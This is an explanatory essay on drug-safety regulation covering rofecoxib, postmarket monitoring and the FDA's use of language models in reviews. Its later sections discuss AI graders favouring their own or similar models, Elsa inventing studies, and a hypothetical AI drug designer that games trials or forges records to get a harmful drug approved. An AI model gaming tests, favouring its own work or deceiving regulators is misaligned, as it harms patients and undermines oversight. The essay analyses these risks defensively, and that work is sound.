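Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart, as aspirin does. VIGOR had no placebo arm, so it couldn't rule this out. But to explain the result, naproxen would have had to prevent about 80% of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. The FDA discussed the results with outside advisers in February 2001 and added information about heart risk to the label in April 2002. Merck kept selling the drug and sold about $2.5 billion of it in 2003.

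Evidence of rofecoxib's risks came from APPROVe, a trial designed to test whether the drug prevented growths in the bowel. The trial compared rofecoxib with a placebo for up to three years. Of 1,287 patients on rofecoxib, 46 had a heart attack, stroke or other problem caused by a clot, compared with 26 of 1,299 on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug on September 30, 2004. By then about 20 million Americans and more than 80 million people worldwide had taken it.

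Doctors had little chance of noticing the danger themselves. In APPROVe, rofecoxib caused about 0.7 extra heart attacks, strokes or similar events per 100 patients each year. A doctor with 50 such patients would have seen one extra event roughly every three years, among people old enough to have them without the drug.

Large databases of patient records could have helped to detect rofecoxib's heart risk sooner. At the rates seen in APPROVe, following about 4,600 people per arm for a year would be enough to detect the difference. A health system with 50,000 users of each drug in its records would collect that much data in about five weeks, though it would have to show that the two groups were comparable. David Graham of the FDA and colleagues studied members of Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health system, and found that rofecoxib users had a 59% higher risk of serious heart disease than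 users of a similar drug, celecoxib. But they did not present these results until August 2004, a month before the withdrawal.

Pooling the existing trials might have settled sooner whether rofecoxib harmed the heart. Peter Jüni and colleagues later pooled the randomized trials and found that the evidence by the end of 2000 already showed about twice the risk of a heart attack. Much of the delay came after the first warning, when nobody ran a trial to test for harm to the heart. Merck had little reason to start one, and the FDA had no general power to order a safety study of a drug already on sale. Graham and colleagues estimated that rofecoxib caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The estimate is rough because it applies risks from trials to everyone who took the drug.

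In 2007 Congress gave the FDA power to require safety studies and label changes after approval, and told it to build the system that became Sentinel.

### How often new dangers emerge

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed the 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. For 71 of them (32%), the FDA later issued a safety communication or its most serious warning, or the drug left the market for safety reasons. Only three drugs left the market for this reason. The first such event came a median of 4.2 years after approval. Events were about twice as frequent for drugs with accelerated approval, and for drugs approved close to the FDA's deadline.

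A newer study by Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (2026), found a lower rate, with such actions for 130 of 560 drugs approved from 2001 to 2019, or 23%. Withdrawals affected 1.4% (AJMC). Problems with some of the newer drugs have had less time to emerge. The rate also depends on which actions are counted. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* included less serious new warnings and found at least one safety action for 36 of 52 cancer drugs.

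It is unclear how much the 2007 law helped. Among drugs with a safety action in their first five years, the median time to that action fell from 3.1 to 1.8 years. Across all drugs, though, Doernberg and colleagues found no statistically significant change in the time to a first safety action. Drugs for rare diseases took about eight times as long to reach that point as other drugs, probably because few people take them. If AI produces many drugs that each serve a small group, their dangers could take longer to find even if the total number of patients grows.

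### Late and unfinished studies

*Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* found that 88% of the drugs approved from 2009 to 2012 came with at least one required study. According to the FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms*, 489 of the 1,636 required studies open in September 2024, or 30%, were off schedule. The share was about 25% for safety studies and 41% for studies in children.

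The other 70% were "on schedule", but more than half of those had not yet begun. Following one year's studies over time is a better test. Of the 316 studies that the FDA required in fiscal 2018, companies had fulfilled 35% by September 2024, and 24% were delayed. The FDA had released companies from another 20% because the studies were no longer feasible or useful, or the drugs had left the market. The rest were waiting to start, still running or under review.

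According to RAPS, Steven Woloshin and colleagues found that 20% of post-approval studies imposed in 2009 and 2010 had not started five to six years later. FDA officials objected that the figure mixed required studies with voluntary ones and ignored justified delays. They said 88% of required studies were on schedule. Both figures can be right, since a study with a distant deadline can be on schedule without having enrolled anyone. *The Seventeenth Review of the Backlog of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments*, from the FDA, reports that by the end of 2024, companies had fulfilled 72% of 1,553 drug studies that were open in 2007, and the FDA had released them from another 26%.

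A July 2026 study by Maximilian Siebert and colleagues had more encouraging results. Companies had completed 76 of 88 post-approval trials, or 86%, Al-Faruque reported. But the 88 trials came from eight years of approvals, and the FDA now imposes about 300 requirements a year, so they can't represent all required studies. Companies had also published results from only 75% of the completed safety trials, compared with 94% of the efficacy trials.

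Delays in post-approval studies matter most when the studies concern a real danger. In 2021 the FDA approved Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases, although some of its own experts objected that the safety data were limited. The agency required a safety study of 300 patients. Hilzenrath (2026) reports in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* that only 21 had enrolled by autumn 2025. Liver damage was one of the risks the study was supposed to measure, and the FDA had meanwhile identified dozens of cases that the drug had possibly or probably caused. In April 2026 the agency proposed to withdraw the approval.

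### A new reporting system, and what AI adds

In March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which is meant to replace separate databases for drugs, vaccines, devices, food and other products. Seven older databases cost about $37 million a year to run, and the agency expects to save $120 million over five years (The ASCO Post). The FDA now publishes adverse event reports in real time instead of quarterly, according to Pharmaceutical Commerce's *FDA Vowes Improved Adverse Event Reporting With AEMS*.

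Outside researchers can therefore spot a cluster of cases up to three months sooner. That would have helped little with rofecoxib, because nobody connected ordinary heart attacks with the drug. Faster publication may also produce more false alarms if early reports attract news coverage and that coverage prompts more reports.

AI could help find drug reactions that doctors never report. The Swedish physician Mikael Hoffmann argues in Drug Safety Matters' *#49 Rethinking ADR reporting in clinical practice* that campaigns to increase reporting fail because doctors care most about the patient in front of them. He proposes making it easier to document drug reactions in the patient's record. Language models could then search those records, including information in the notes that billing codes don't capture.

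Results so far support using AI as an assistant. David Carrell and colleagues (2023) trained software to identify anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, from insurance data, and found that adding doctors' notes improved its accuracy. At a second health system, however, the software found only 56% of the real cases. Of the cases it flagged there, 78% were real, a modest gain over the 65% of all possible cases that were real. Newer language models read notes much better, but they can invent details. In 2025 Joe Hakim and colleagues therefore built checks to catch wrong drug names and side effects when a language model translates safety reports. These evaluations test how well software handles documents, which is easier than testing whether it helps regulators find real dangers sooner.

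Even accurate software can produce far more false flags than correct ones when a harm is rare. Suppose it searches the records of a million users for a harm that affects 1 in 10,000. If it finds 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it will produce 90 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones. People or a second system would have to check them. AI also can't correct for bias in who receives a drug if the records don't include the doctor's reason for choosing it.

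### Approving earlier and watching more closely

Monitoring can replace part of a trial when a harm is frequent, quick and distinctive. Suppose doctors report one case in ten and regulators notice after three reports. On average, about 30 people will have been harmed by then, however rare the harm is. Reaching that point takes about 6,000 users if the harm affects one in 200, and 300,000 if it affects one in 10,000. No ordinary trial would reliably find the rarer harm, so monitoring is the only practical way to detect it. For the more common one, a trial with 600 people on the drug would produce about three cases, and researchers would be watching for them. Approving the drug earlier and relying on monitoring would expose more people to the drug to learn the same thing.

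| Kind of problem | Example | Can monitoring find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Quick and distinctive | Bowel blockage after RotaShield | Usually, even if it is rare |
| Small rise in a common disease | Heart attacks on rofecoxib | Only with good records and a fair comparison |
| Late effect | Cancer in the daughters of women who took diethylstilbestrol | Often only after decades of use |
| Lack of benefit | High-dose chemotherapy for breast cancer | Rarely, without random assignment |

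Long trials are rarely a practical way to find late effects either. From the 1940s, doctors gave pregnant women the hormone diethylstilbestrol to prevent miscarriage. In 1971 Arthur Herbst and colleagues studied eight young women with a vaginal cancer almost unknown at their age, and found that the mothers of seven had taken the drug. Doctors could trace the cause because the cancer was so unusual, but by then millions of women had taken the hormone. If the drug had instead caused more cases of a common cancer, the link might have taken much longer to find. Approving a drug a year or two earlier does little to change the risk of late effects, though more people may take the drug before anyone learns of them.

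The strongest reason not to rely on monitoring is that it is bad at detecting when a drug doesn't work. People don't file reports when a drug fails to prevent a heart attack, and patients who recover naturally often credit the treatment. Of the 24 Korean studies, 22 measured effectiveness, and none found results seriously out of line with earlier trials. But the studies had no control arms, so they could not show that the drugs worked. Since most drugs that fail in phase 2 fail because they don't work, approving drugs at that point and watching for side effects would leave many useless ones on sale.

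Earlier approval would be much safer if monitoring included random assignment. When a new drug is in short supply, a health service could decide by lottery which hospitals receive it first, then compare deaths and hospital admissions between those hospitals and the ones still waiting. A simple trial like RECOVERY could randomize individual patients instead. Such trials are best started before approval because recruiting patients is hard once the drug is on sale, as it is for confirmatory trials.

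## AI in regulatory review and the independence of the check

After a trial ends, a regulator must interpret its results. Until recently, people did nearly all of this work, but FDA staff now use language models for part of it. Drug companies use similar models to find drugs and write applications. If those models tend to make the same mistakes, an error could pass from the company to the regulator unnoticed.

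### What reviewers do with an application

An FDA review team usually includes a doctor, a statistician, a toxicologist, a pharmacologist and a chemist. The statistician reruns the company's main analysis and tries other reasonable methods to see whether the benefit still appears. When FDA statistician Tristan Massie did this for Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, he concluded that the company's data did not show that the drug worked, but the agency's clinical reviewers disagreed.

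Inspectors visit factories and some of the clinics that ran the trial. In 2002 they went to the office of Anne Kirkman Campbell, an Alabama doctor who had enrolled about 400 people in a safety trial of the antibiotic Ketek. They compared the trial data with patients' records and found signs of fraud, and Campbell later went to prison. Someone reading only the application could not have made that comparison.

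Throughout the review, staff send the company questions. For a difficult decision, the agency may also consult a committee of outside experts, though it can reject their advice, as it did with aducanumab.

### Elsa and the FDA's agents

In June 2025 the FDA gave all its staff Elsa, an assistant built on a large language model. Staff were already using it to speed up reviews of trial plans and to choose inspection targets. In December the agency added agents, which carry out multi-step tasks. The FDA said the agents could be used for pre-market reviews and for checking reviews, among other tasks, and that staff could choose whether to use them.

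In May 2026 the FDA released Elsa 4.0, which can analyse data, draw charts and search the web. The agency also began connecting Elsa to HALO, a new platform that combines more than 40 collections of applications and other records. Staff had previously uploaded documents to Elsa themselves.

| Part of the review | What staff can use AI for |
|---|---|
| Reading the application | Searching, summarizing, comparing labels and test reports |
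| Re-analysing the data | Writing code, calculating, drawing charts |
| Inspecting sites | Choosing targets and identifying low-risk factories |
| Questioning the company | Drafting letters |
| Monitoring after approval | Summarizing reports of side effects |

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, testified in April 2026 that more than 90% of FDA reviewers were using AI to speed up approvals, according to Sidley's *FDA's Elsa at Eleven Months*. That figure doesn't show whether they used it to tidy meeting notes or judge trials. The agency says experts verify the inputs, analyses and outputs of Elsa, its AI tool.

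### Time saved and errors made

The best-known evidence that Elsa saves time is anecdotal. Marty Makary, then the commissioner, said one reviewer had told him that a task that had taken two to three days now took six minutes. An official in the pilot programme said something similar, but King & Spalding, a law firm, noted that the FDA's announcement gave no details of the pilot. These anecdotes don't show how long the reviewers spent checking the results, or whether whole reviews finished sooner.

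Early accounts of Elsa's accuracy conflicted. In *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025), one reviewer said that Elsa had made only two minor mistakes when asked about uploaded test reports. But Gizmodo reported that three of the six current and former employees CNN interviewed in July 2025 said Elsa made up studies. A reviewer quoted in NOTUS's *'They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software'* had stopped using it for letters that cited FDA guidance after it produced a quotation so believable that colleagues went looking for the document, which didn't exist. A health department spokesperson replied that such models "inherently hallucinate" and that the FDA had added safeguards and training.

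These accounts are compatible, because a model is less likely to make things up when it answers from a supplied document than when it relies on its training. Now that Elsa can search the agency's files, invented citations should be rarer and easier to catch.

Judging evidence is harder. At a conference in May 2026, Steven Musser, an FDA food-safety official, warned that AI might report that 100 papers found a substance dangerous and three did not, without considering which studies were better. According to *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* (Turow, 2026), officials also said that answers can vary from one query to the next. They reported 98% accuracy for software that removes trade secrets from documents before release. If that means the software misses 2% of confidential passages, it would miss ten in a file that contained 500. The FDA also has a system called REN Bench for testing language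 models against its own data, but Turow reports no scores from it.

A tool's past performance may also stop being relevant when the agency changes the underlying model. Elsa first ran on Anthropic's Claude. In March 2026 the health department began withdrawing Claude after President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. An employee told NOTUS that the withdrawal would wipe out 18 months of work and that no other model was as good for study reviews or statistical code (*HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic's Claude*). A court paused the order later that month, but *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026) reports that the FDA had moved Elsa to Google's Gemini by May.

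### Europe and Britain

The EMA has also started by using AI to find information. Its Scientific Explorer helps European regulators search earlier scientific and regulatory documents, and Turow mentions another AI initiative, Regulus. In 2024 the EMA and the national agencies issued principles for their staff on using language models, including protecting confidential data and cross-checking the output.

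The European Medicines Agency's scientific committee has another safeguard: it appoints two of its members to lead each assessment, usually with teams from different national agencies. If one team misses a fault, the other may find it. This protection would weaken if both teams relied on the same AI model's summary.

In 2020 Britain's MHRA bought AI software to process reports of suspected side effects from COVID-19 vaccines, because it expected more reports than its staff could handle. This is a fairly safe use, because staff can compare the software's output with the original report. The FDA appears to have gone further than the MHRA by offering all its reviewers general-purpose agents.

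### An agency short of people

The FDA laid off about 3,500 employees in April 2025, some of whom worked on drug reviews. It began rehiring some of them the next month, but others left or retired early. Bilodeau's *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (November 12, 2026) reported more than 1,000 vacancies. Staffing was already a weakness before the layoffs. The US government's audit office, the GAO, found in *FDA* (2026) that trouble recruiting, keeping and training staff had led to failures in oversight.

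The people in charge of AI at the FDA have changed too. Makary resigned in May 2026, and Jeremy Walsh, the chief AI officer, and Sridhar Mantha, the acting chief information officer, also left. The agency appointed a deputy commissioner for technology and AI in September, according to RAPS's *FDA names permanent CDER, CBER directors, new deputy commissioner for AI*. But it still has no permanent commissioner, since Trump nominated Heidi Overton in August and withdrew the nomination in November. On November 30, Kennedy announced that Sara Brenner would become acting commissioner, replacing Kyle Diamantas, who was also a temporary head. *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reports that some analysts now expect the FDA to have no permanent commissioner for the rest of Trump's term.

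Robert Califf, a former commissioner, wrote in November that the remaining staff were mostly meeting their review deadlines and that basic decision-making was intact. In *Federal Service* (2026), he saw the damage in less visible work: advice to companies, inspections and monitoring after approval.

Drug companies pay fees that fund much of the FDA's work, and in return the agency commits to finishing most reviews by set deadlines. Those deadlines help explain why a short-staffed agency turns to AI. A skipped check is harder to notice than a missed deadline and may never be discovered.

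FDA officials say that staff used to spend about half their time gathering information. Suppose a review took 100 hours, 50 for gathering and 50 for judgement, and the agency now has only 80 hours for it. Without AI, reviewers have 30 hours left for judgement. If AI reduces the gathering to 10 hours, they have 70, more than the original 50. But they also have to verify what the AI produced. If that takes more than 20 hours, they have less than 50 hours for judgement, and the easiest way to get more is to verify less.

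### When two checks share their mistakes

Suppose a company's quality check misses 10% of the faults in its applications, and the regulator's review also misses 10%. If the two are independent, both miss only 1% of faults. In general:

Probability that both miss a fault = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Here m₁ and m₂ are the shares of faults that each check misses. The correlation ρ is 0 if a miss by one check tells us nothing about whether the other will miss the same fault, and higher if they tend to miss the same ones. The formula is the standard definition of correlation, rearranged. With both miss rates at 10%, it gives these results:

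| Error correlation | Faults that both checks miss | Share of the first check's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 18% |
| 1 | 10% | None |

At a correlation of 0.5, more than five times as many faults get through as with independent checks. A much weaker reviewer who missed 40% of faults, but independently of the company's check, would do better, leaving 4% undetected. A regulator choosing an AI reviewer should therefore consider which faults the model misses as well as its overall accuracy.

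### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choices among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would match a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the most accurate models made very similar errors even when different companies had built them.

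Some of this similarity comes from the questions, because some wrong answers are tempting to people as well as models. Two human reviewers with the same training would also share some mistakes. The 60% figure is not an estimate of ρ, because it leaves out the questions that only one of the two models got wrong.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Shashwat Goel and colleagues, compared the mistakes of 130 models, adjusting for the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. More capable models made more similar mistakes. The researchers also had nine models grade other models' answers. The graders gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for those models' accuracy.

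Models can also favour their own work. *Play Favorites* (Evangelia Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2025) compared nine models' ratings of more than 5,000 responses with those of human experts. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own responses and those of related models. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models on mathematics, facts and code, which have checkable answers. Much of the self-preference was deserved, because the stronger models were usually right. When they were wrong, however, they were more likely than weaker models to prefer their own answer. Reasoning at length before judging reduced this tendency.

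Newer models make fewer mistakes, which helps even if the remaining mistakes are more alike. None of these experiments used drug applications, so the correlation between the errors of a company's AI and those of a regulator's AI is unknown, but the results make it unsafe to assume that it is zero.

### Similar models at every step

Suppose an AI system chooses a drug's target and molecule, a similar model helps write the application, and another helps the FDA review it. The reviewing model may accept a mistaken target because it learned from the same literature as the system that chose the target.

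They could also make the same statistical mistake. Imagine a useless drug in a trial with 100 patients per arm, where 50 in each arm improve. In the drug arm, 15 of the patients who don't improve have side effects and drop out. If the company leaves them out of the analysis, the drug seems to help 50 of 85 patients, or 59%, compared with 50% on placebo. A model trained on many published papers that handle dropouts this way might do the same in the company's analysis and accept it in the FDA's review.

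Companies are already testing AI agents for medical writing and regulatory work, according to BioSpace's *As FDA Deploys Agentic AI, Pharma Begins Testing the Next Frontier*. Turow also advises them to run applications through AI before filing. This should improve the applications, since a company can correct the faults the model finds. The remaining faults will be the ones the model missed, so if the FDA then uses a similar model, it will find few of them. Reviewers may take the clean result as a second opinion when it mostly repeats the company's own check.

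A shared tool can also repeat one mistake in many reviews. Human reviewers who work separately tend to miss different things. Athni warns that with HALO, an error in retrieving or combining information could spread through the review process. If Elsa misreads a common type of table, it may do so in every application that contains one.

Patient outcomes remain independent of any model, but people or models choose which patients to enrol, which outcomes to measure and how to analyse them. Those choices may not be independent.

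In some trials, AI also helps score the outcome. In 2025 the EMA and then the FDA accepted AIM-NASH, software that helps pathologists judge liver damage in trials for a fatty liver disease. The tissue doesn't depend on the software, so a regulator can ask other pathologists to score the same slides without it.

### Can AI catch what tired humans miss?

Human review is a low standard in some respects. In a 2008 study, Sara Schroter and colleagues put nine major errors into each of several research papers and sent them to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. The reviewers found fewer than three of the nine errors in the first paper on average. FDA reviewers have more time and better data, but they have far more to read. A model can compare every number in an application with every table without fatigue. Califf told NOTUS that AI could also take over tedious tasks, which would give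 reviewers more time to check companies' data for fabrication themselves.

Tests of AI on this kind of work were discouraging in 2025. Guijin Son and colleagues gave models 83 published papers containing 91 errors serious enough for a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of them, and only about one in 16 of the errors it reported was among those 91. Current models are much stronger and would probably do better.

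The most convincing evidence that AI can help human checkers comes from breast screening. In a Swedish randomized trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists working with AI found 338 cancers and had 44% fewer scans to read than those working without it, who found 262. Reading an X-ray is a narrower task than reviewing a drug, but the trial tested radiologists and AI working together.

Even a mediocre AI reviewer can help if its errors are independent of the human reviewer's. If a human misses 30% of faults and an AI misses 40%, together they would miss 12%. But people who see the AI's answer first may stop looking for themselves. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from AI. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. If FDA reviewers relied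 on AI so heavily that they missed 80% of the faults it missed, 32% of all faults would get through, slightly more than the 30% missed by the human alone.

AI is therefore most useful as a supplement to a reviewer's own reading. The reviewer can write down a judgement first and then check the model's findings. This takes longer than starting from the model's summary, so a short-staffed agency will find it harder to sustain.

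### Keeping the review independent

The FDA could use a different model family from the drug company's. This should reduce the shared errors caused by using the same product, though Kim's results suggest that accurate models from different developers will still share many errors. Using several models would also help the agency if it had to abandon one again.

Reviewers would be protected against more kinds of error if they worked from raw data. If an FDA statistician writes a new analysis from the trial plan and the patient records, without first seeing the company's code, a mistake in that code can't carry over into the new analysis. The FDA already receives such records for most new drugs. The EMA has traditionally relied more on companies' analyses, and since 2022 it has been running a pilot to test whether it should analyse raw data itself. An inspector with access to the clinic's records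 can still detect invented patients more reliably than a reviewer who has only the raw data.

An agency could estimate how much its reviews miss by planting errors in old applications, as Schroter's team did with papers. If reviewers using AI missed 15 of 60 planted errors, their miss rate would be 25%, with a plausible range of about 16% to 37%. The same test can measure the correlation between two models' misses. If each model missed ten of 100 errors and six of those were the same, ρ would be about 0.56. Planted errors only cover problems that somebody thought of, and the agency would have to keep replacing them so that models didn't learn them.

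Staff could also redo randomly chosen parts of reviews without AI. The FDA's main drug centre approves only about 50 new drugs a year, so repeating one whole review in ten would reveal little about the error rate. Sampling individual analyses from every application would give more information for the same work. The same idea applies to inspections. Since April 2026 the FDA has been testing one-day visits to factories that AI helps identify as low-risk, and most of the first 40 or so found nothing that required action. A short visit may miss problems, so the agency should also fully inspect a random selection of these factories.

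Working without AI helps reviewers keep their skills, which Athni worries they could lose. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found some evidence of such a loss among experienced doctors in Poland. After their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found a precancerous growth in 22% of the colonoscopies they did without it, down from 28% before. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

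None of this works well unless the company and the FDA each know which models the other used. A company could name the models that chose the target, analysed the trial and drafted the application, and the FDA could record which models its reviewers used and for what. The agency's draft framework for sponsors' models does not require all of this information, because it excludes drug discovery and the drafting of applications. Those exclusions make sense if the only question is whether a particular prediction is reliable, but without the missing information the FDA can't tell whether its own AI analysis is independent of the company's.

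## Whether trials can catch a drug designer that intends harm

A regulator could face a designer that wants a bad drug to pass, as well as faults that the company's AI and the regulator's AI both miss by accident. An honestly mistaken designer believes in a drug that doesn't work, as BenevolentAI did with its eczema ointment. A designer that optimizes for the test looks for whatever will pass, whether or not it helps patients. A company chasing profit or an AI system trained to win approvals could behave this way without meaning harm. An adversarial designer wants a harmful product to reach patients.

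Nobody has publicly reported an AI system that tried to get a harmful medicine approved, so any judgement about whether trials would catch one has to rest on what trials cover and on how regulators have dealt with dishonest people.

### What a trial guarantees

A sound randomized trial is equally unlikely to pass a useless drug from any of the three designers. Patients are assigned to the drug at random, so a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing one trial at the usual threshold, whatever its designer believed or wanted. How confident anyone should be in a drug that passes still depends on what share of the designer's drugs work.

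The trial estimates the drug's average effect on the outcomes measured, in the people enrolled, over the period followed. Each part of that description is a limit:

- **Average effect.** Dexamethasone reduced deaths among RECOVERY's patients as a whole, but may have increased them among patients who needed no oxygen.
- **Outcomes measured.** The British COVID-19 study revealed a decline in infected volunteers' memory and reasoning only because researchers had included tests for it.
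- **People enrolled.** Rofecoxib's trials largely kept out people with heart and kidney disease, according to *Using clinical trial data and linked administrative health data*. Yet among people aged 65 and over in Western Australia who took arthritis medicines in 2000, 68.8% also took medicines for heart or vascular disease.
- **Period followed.** Diethylstilbestrol caused cancer decades later, in the daughters of the women who took it.

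An adversarial designer's drug could therefore pass a trial without subverting it, by relieving the disease while also causing harm that the trial was not designed to measure.

### Where regulators expect harms to appear

No trial can measure everything, so regulators rely on experience of where harms usually appear. The European Medicines Agency's *Population Exposure* (1995) sets out an international standard for drugs taken long-term for diseases that aren't life-threatening. About 1,500 people should take the drug before approval, including 300 to 600 for six months and 100 for a year. If none of those 100 has a serious reaction, the highest plausible yearly rate is 3%, by the rule of three. Under the standard, companies aren't expected to find harms that affect fewer than one patient in 1,000.

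These numbers are based on the observation that most side effects first appear within a few months. The guideline recommends longer or larger studies if something raises concern, such as animal results, experience with related drugs, or the way the drug acts in the body.

Trials of the usual size and length are a reasonable check on accidental harms, because those harms aren't designed to avoid detection. As an invented example, suppose 10% of new drugs have a serious harm, and trials would reveal 90% of these harms. After clean trials, the chance that a drug has such a harm falls from 10% to about 1%. Now suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that the designer is hostile and knows what the trials cover. It would design a drug whose harm the trials would miss, so after clean trials the chance of serious harm would still be about 10%. A clean safety record is therefore much weaker evidence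 against deliberate harm than against accidental harm.

The reasons for extending a study are also less useful against an adversary, because they depend on somebody outside the company knowing enough about the drug to be worried. With an unfamiliar molecule, the designer may know far more than anyone else.

### Companies that know their drug is useless

Regulators already deal with people who have a stake in a trial's result. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) considers whether a trial would still be profitable for a company that knows its drug doesn't work. In its example, the trial costs $10 million and passes 5% of useless drugs and 80% of good ones. If approval is worth $100 million, the company expects to lose $5 million, so it doesn't run the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, it expects to gain $40 million. If companies then ran trials on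 20 useless drugs for every good one, 56% of the approved drugs would be useless.

They also estimated what a company could expect to gain by testing a placebo under three simplified versions of FDA practice, assuming the trials cost $50 million in total.

| Evidence required | Chance that a placebo passes | Approval worth $1 billion | Worth $10 billion | Worth $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
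| Two successful trials | 0.06% | −$49 million | −$44 million | +$13 million |
| One trial at a stricter threshold | 0.5% | −$45 million | 0 | +$450 million |
| Success in either of two trials | 4.9% | −$1 million | +$444 million | +$4.9 billion |

By the same arithmetic, a bluff that takes one $50 million trial at the ordinary 2.5% threshold would break even if approval were worth $2 billion. Bates and colleagues treat $1 billion to $10 billion as typical, so the FDA's single-trial default could make bluffing profitable unless the agency is strict about the confirmatory evidence. Cheaper trials would have a similar effect, since halving the cost of a trial halves the profit needed for a bluff to break even.

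Companies also choose how large a trial to run. In the model from *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025), a company whose drug is worse than the existing treatment does best with the smallest trial allowed. This is a good argument for regulators to set a minimum size.

All this deterrence works by making companies expect to lose money. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) uses the term "malicious agents" for companies that knowingly test a placebo, but even those companies want a profit. An expected loss would not deter a designer whose aim was to cause harm.

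### Falsified and withheld results

The guarantee also holds only if the data are real. Anne Kirkman Campbell, the doctor who committed the Ketek fraud, enrolled more patients than any other investigator in that trial. More than 200 of her 407 patients had not taken part and one did not exist, according to the FDA's *Notice of Opportunity for Hearing; Maria Anne Kirkman Campbell, M.D* (2007). A court sentenced her to 57 months in prison and ordered her to repay the manufacturer, Aventis, about $926,000.

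Other people had seen signs of the fraud. The chairman described them at a House Committee on Energy and Commerce hearing, recorded in *Ketek Clinical Study Fraud* (2008). Campbell's first 300 patients had reported no side effects, and every patient had supposedly taken the medicine exactly as instructed. Ann Marie Cisneros, who worked for the firm monitoring the trial, visited the clinic in February 2002 and was worried enough to call the trial's ethics board, which did nothing. Neither the board, the monitoring firm nor Aventis alerted the FDA, whose inspection was a routine audit.

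In March 2004, FDA inspectors wrote that they could not vouch for data from any site in the Ketek trial, according to *Grassley slams FDA for citing fraudulent safety study*, a statement from a US senator's office. The agency approved Ketek that year anyway, using side-effect reports from Germany and France, where the drug was already on sale. Wood (2006) describes a published letter in which David Graham of the FDA objected that those reports could not have revealed the danger, so the lack of a warning in them did not show that the drug was safe. Reports of liver failure, some of it fatal, emerged in January 2006, according to FDAnews' *Ketek Case Shows FDA Actions, Ultimate Impact of Falsified Data* (2010).

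GlaxoSmithKline withheld results from trials of the antidepressant paroxetine in children and adolescents. It ran at least five such trials but published only one, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*. The unpublished trials did not show that the drug worked, and they suggested it might increase suicidal behaviour. New York's attorney general sued in 2004, and in the settlement the company agreed to post summaries of its trial results online.

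The published trial, Study 329, was also misleading. Researchers later obtained the original forms for 34% of its 275 participants and judged that some suicidal events had been given milder labels, such as "mood lability". They concluded that the trial had shown neither safety nor efficacy (*Sharing Individual Participant Data within the Context of the Trial Reporting System*).

### The defences that followed

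Registration makes it harder to hide a whole trial. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required investigators to register a trial before enrolling patients, and a 2007 US law required investigators to register most drug trials after phase 1 and report their results. Registries also reveal what journal articles leave out. *Duty to Warn* describes a comparison of 142 psychiatric drug trials in which 62.3% of the deaths and 53.3% of the suicides listed in company registries were missing from the journal articles.

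Checking individual patient records can expose fabrication that is not visible in summary data. *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) examined 526 trials submitted to one journal and found false data in 44% of those with individual patient records and 2% of those without. The 44% is not a fair estimate of how common fraud is, because the journal first requested records from suspicious trials and later from the countries that submitted the most. The trials were also not applications to a drug regulator. Still, the difference is too large to dismiss. Fabricated data can also affect treatment. Several reviews concluded that ivermectin reduced deaths from COVID-19, until researchers excluded trials that seemed to be partly or wholly invented (*Protocol for the development of a tool (INSPECT-SR)*).

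Registration, site inspection and access to raw data would all work against an AI designer, because they check claims against dates, documents and patients. Searching spreadsheets for suspicious patterns is the least secure of these methods. Carlisle at first overlooked some crude copying, and a capable AI could presumably forge more convincing records, though it could not produce a patient for an inspector to meet.

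Other defences depended on people who had a conscience or something to lose. An AI system has no medical licence to lose and no fear of prison. The company that uses it can still be liable, which gives its managers a reason to check the system's work. But staff can report only what they know, and if AI also replaces the people who monitor trials, there will be fewer potential whistleblowers. The Ketek case is mildly encouraging because a routine audit succeeded even though Cisneros's warning failed.

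Faking a large trial also requires control of its records, which a drug designer doesn't normally have. Companies and regulators should keep it that way by not letting the system that designed a drug assign patients to treatment groups or handle the results.

### Is medicine a safe first job for powerful AI?

AI companies promote medicine as a use for their systems. OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026) begins its case with the lives the life sciences have saved. Another argument for putting powerful AI to work on medicine early is that people can test the results. A thousand patients can try a new drug while another thousand take a placebo, but nobody can test an AI's foreign policy advice that way.

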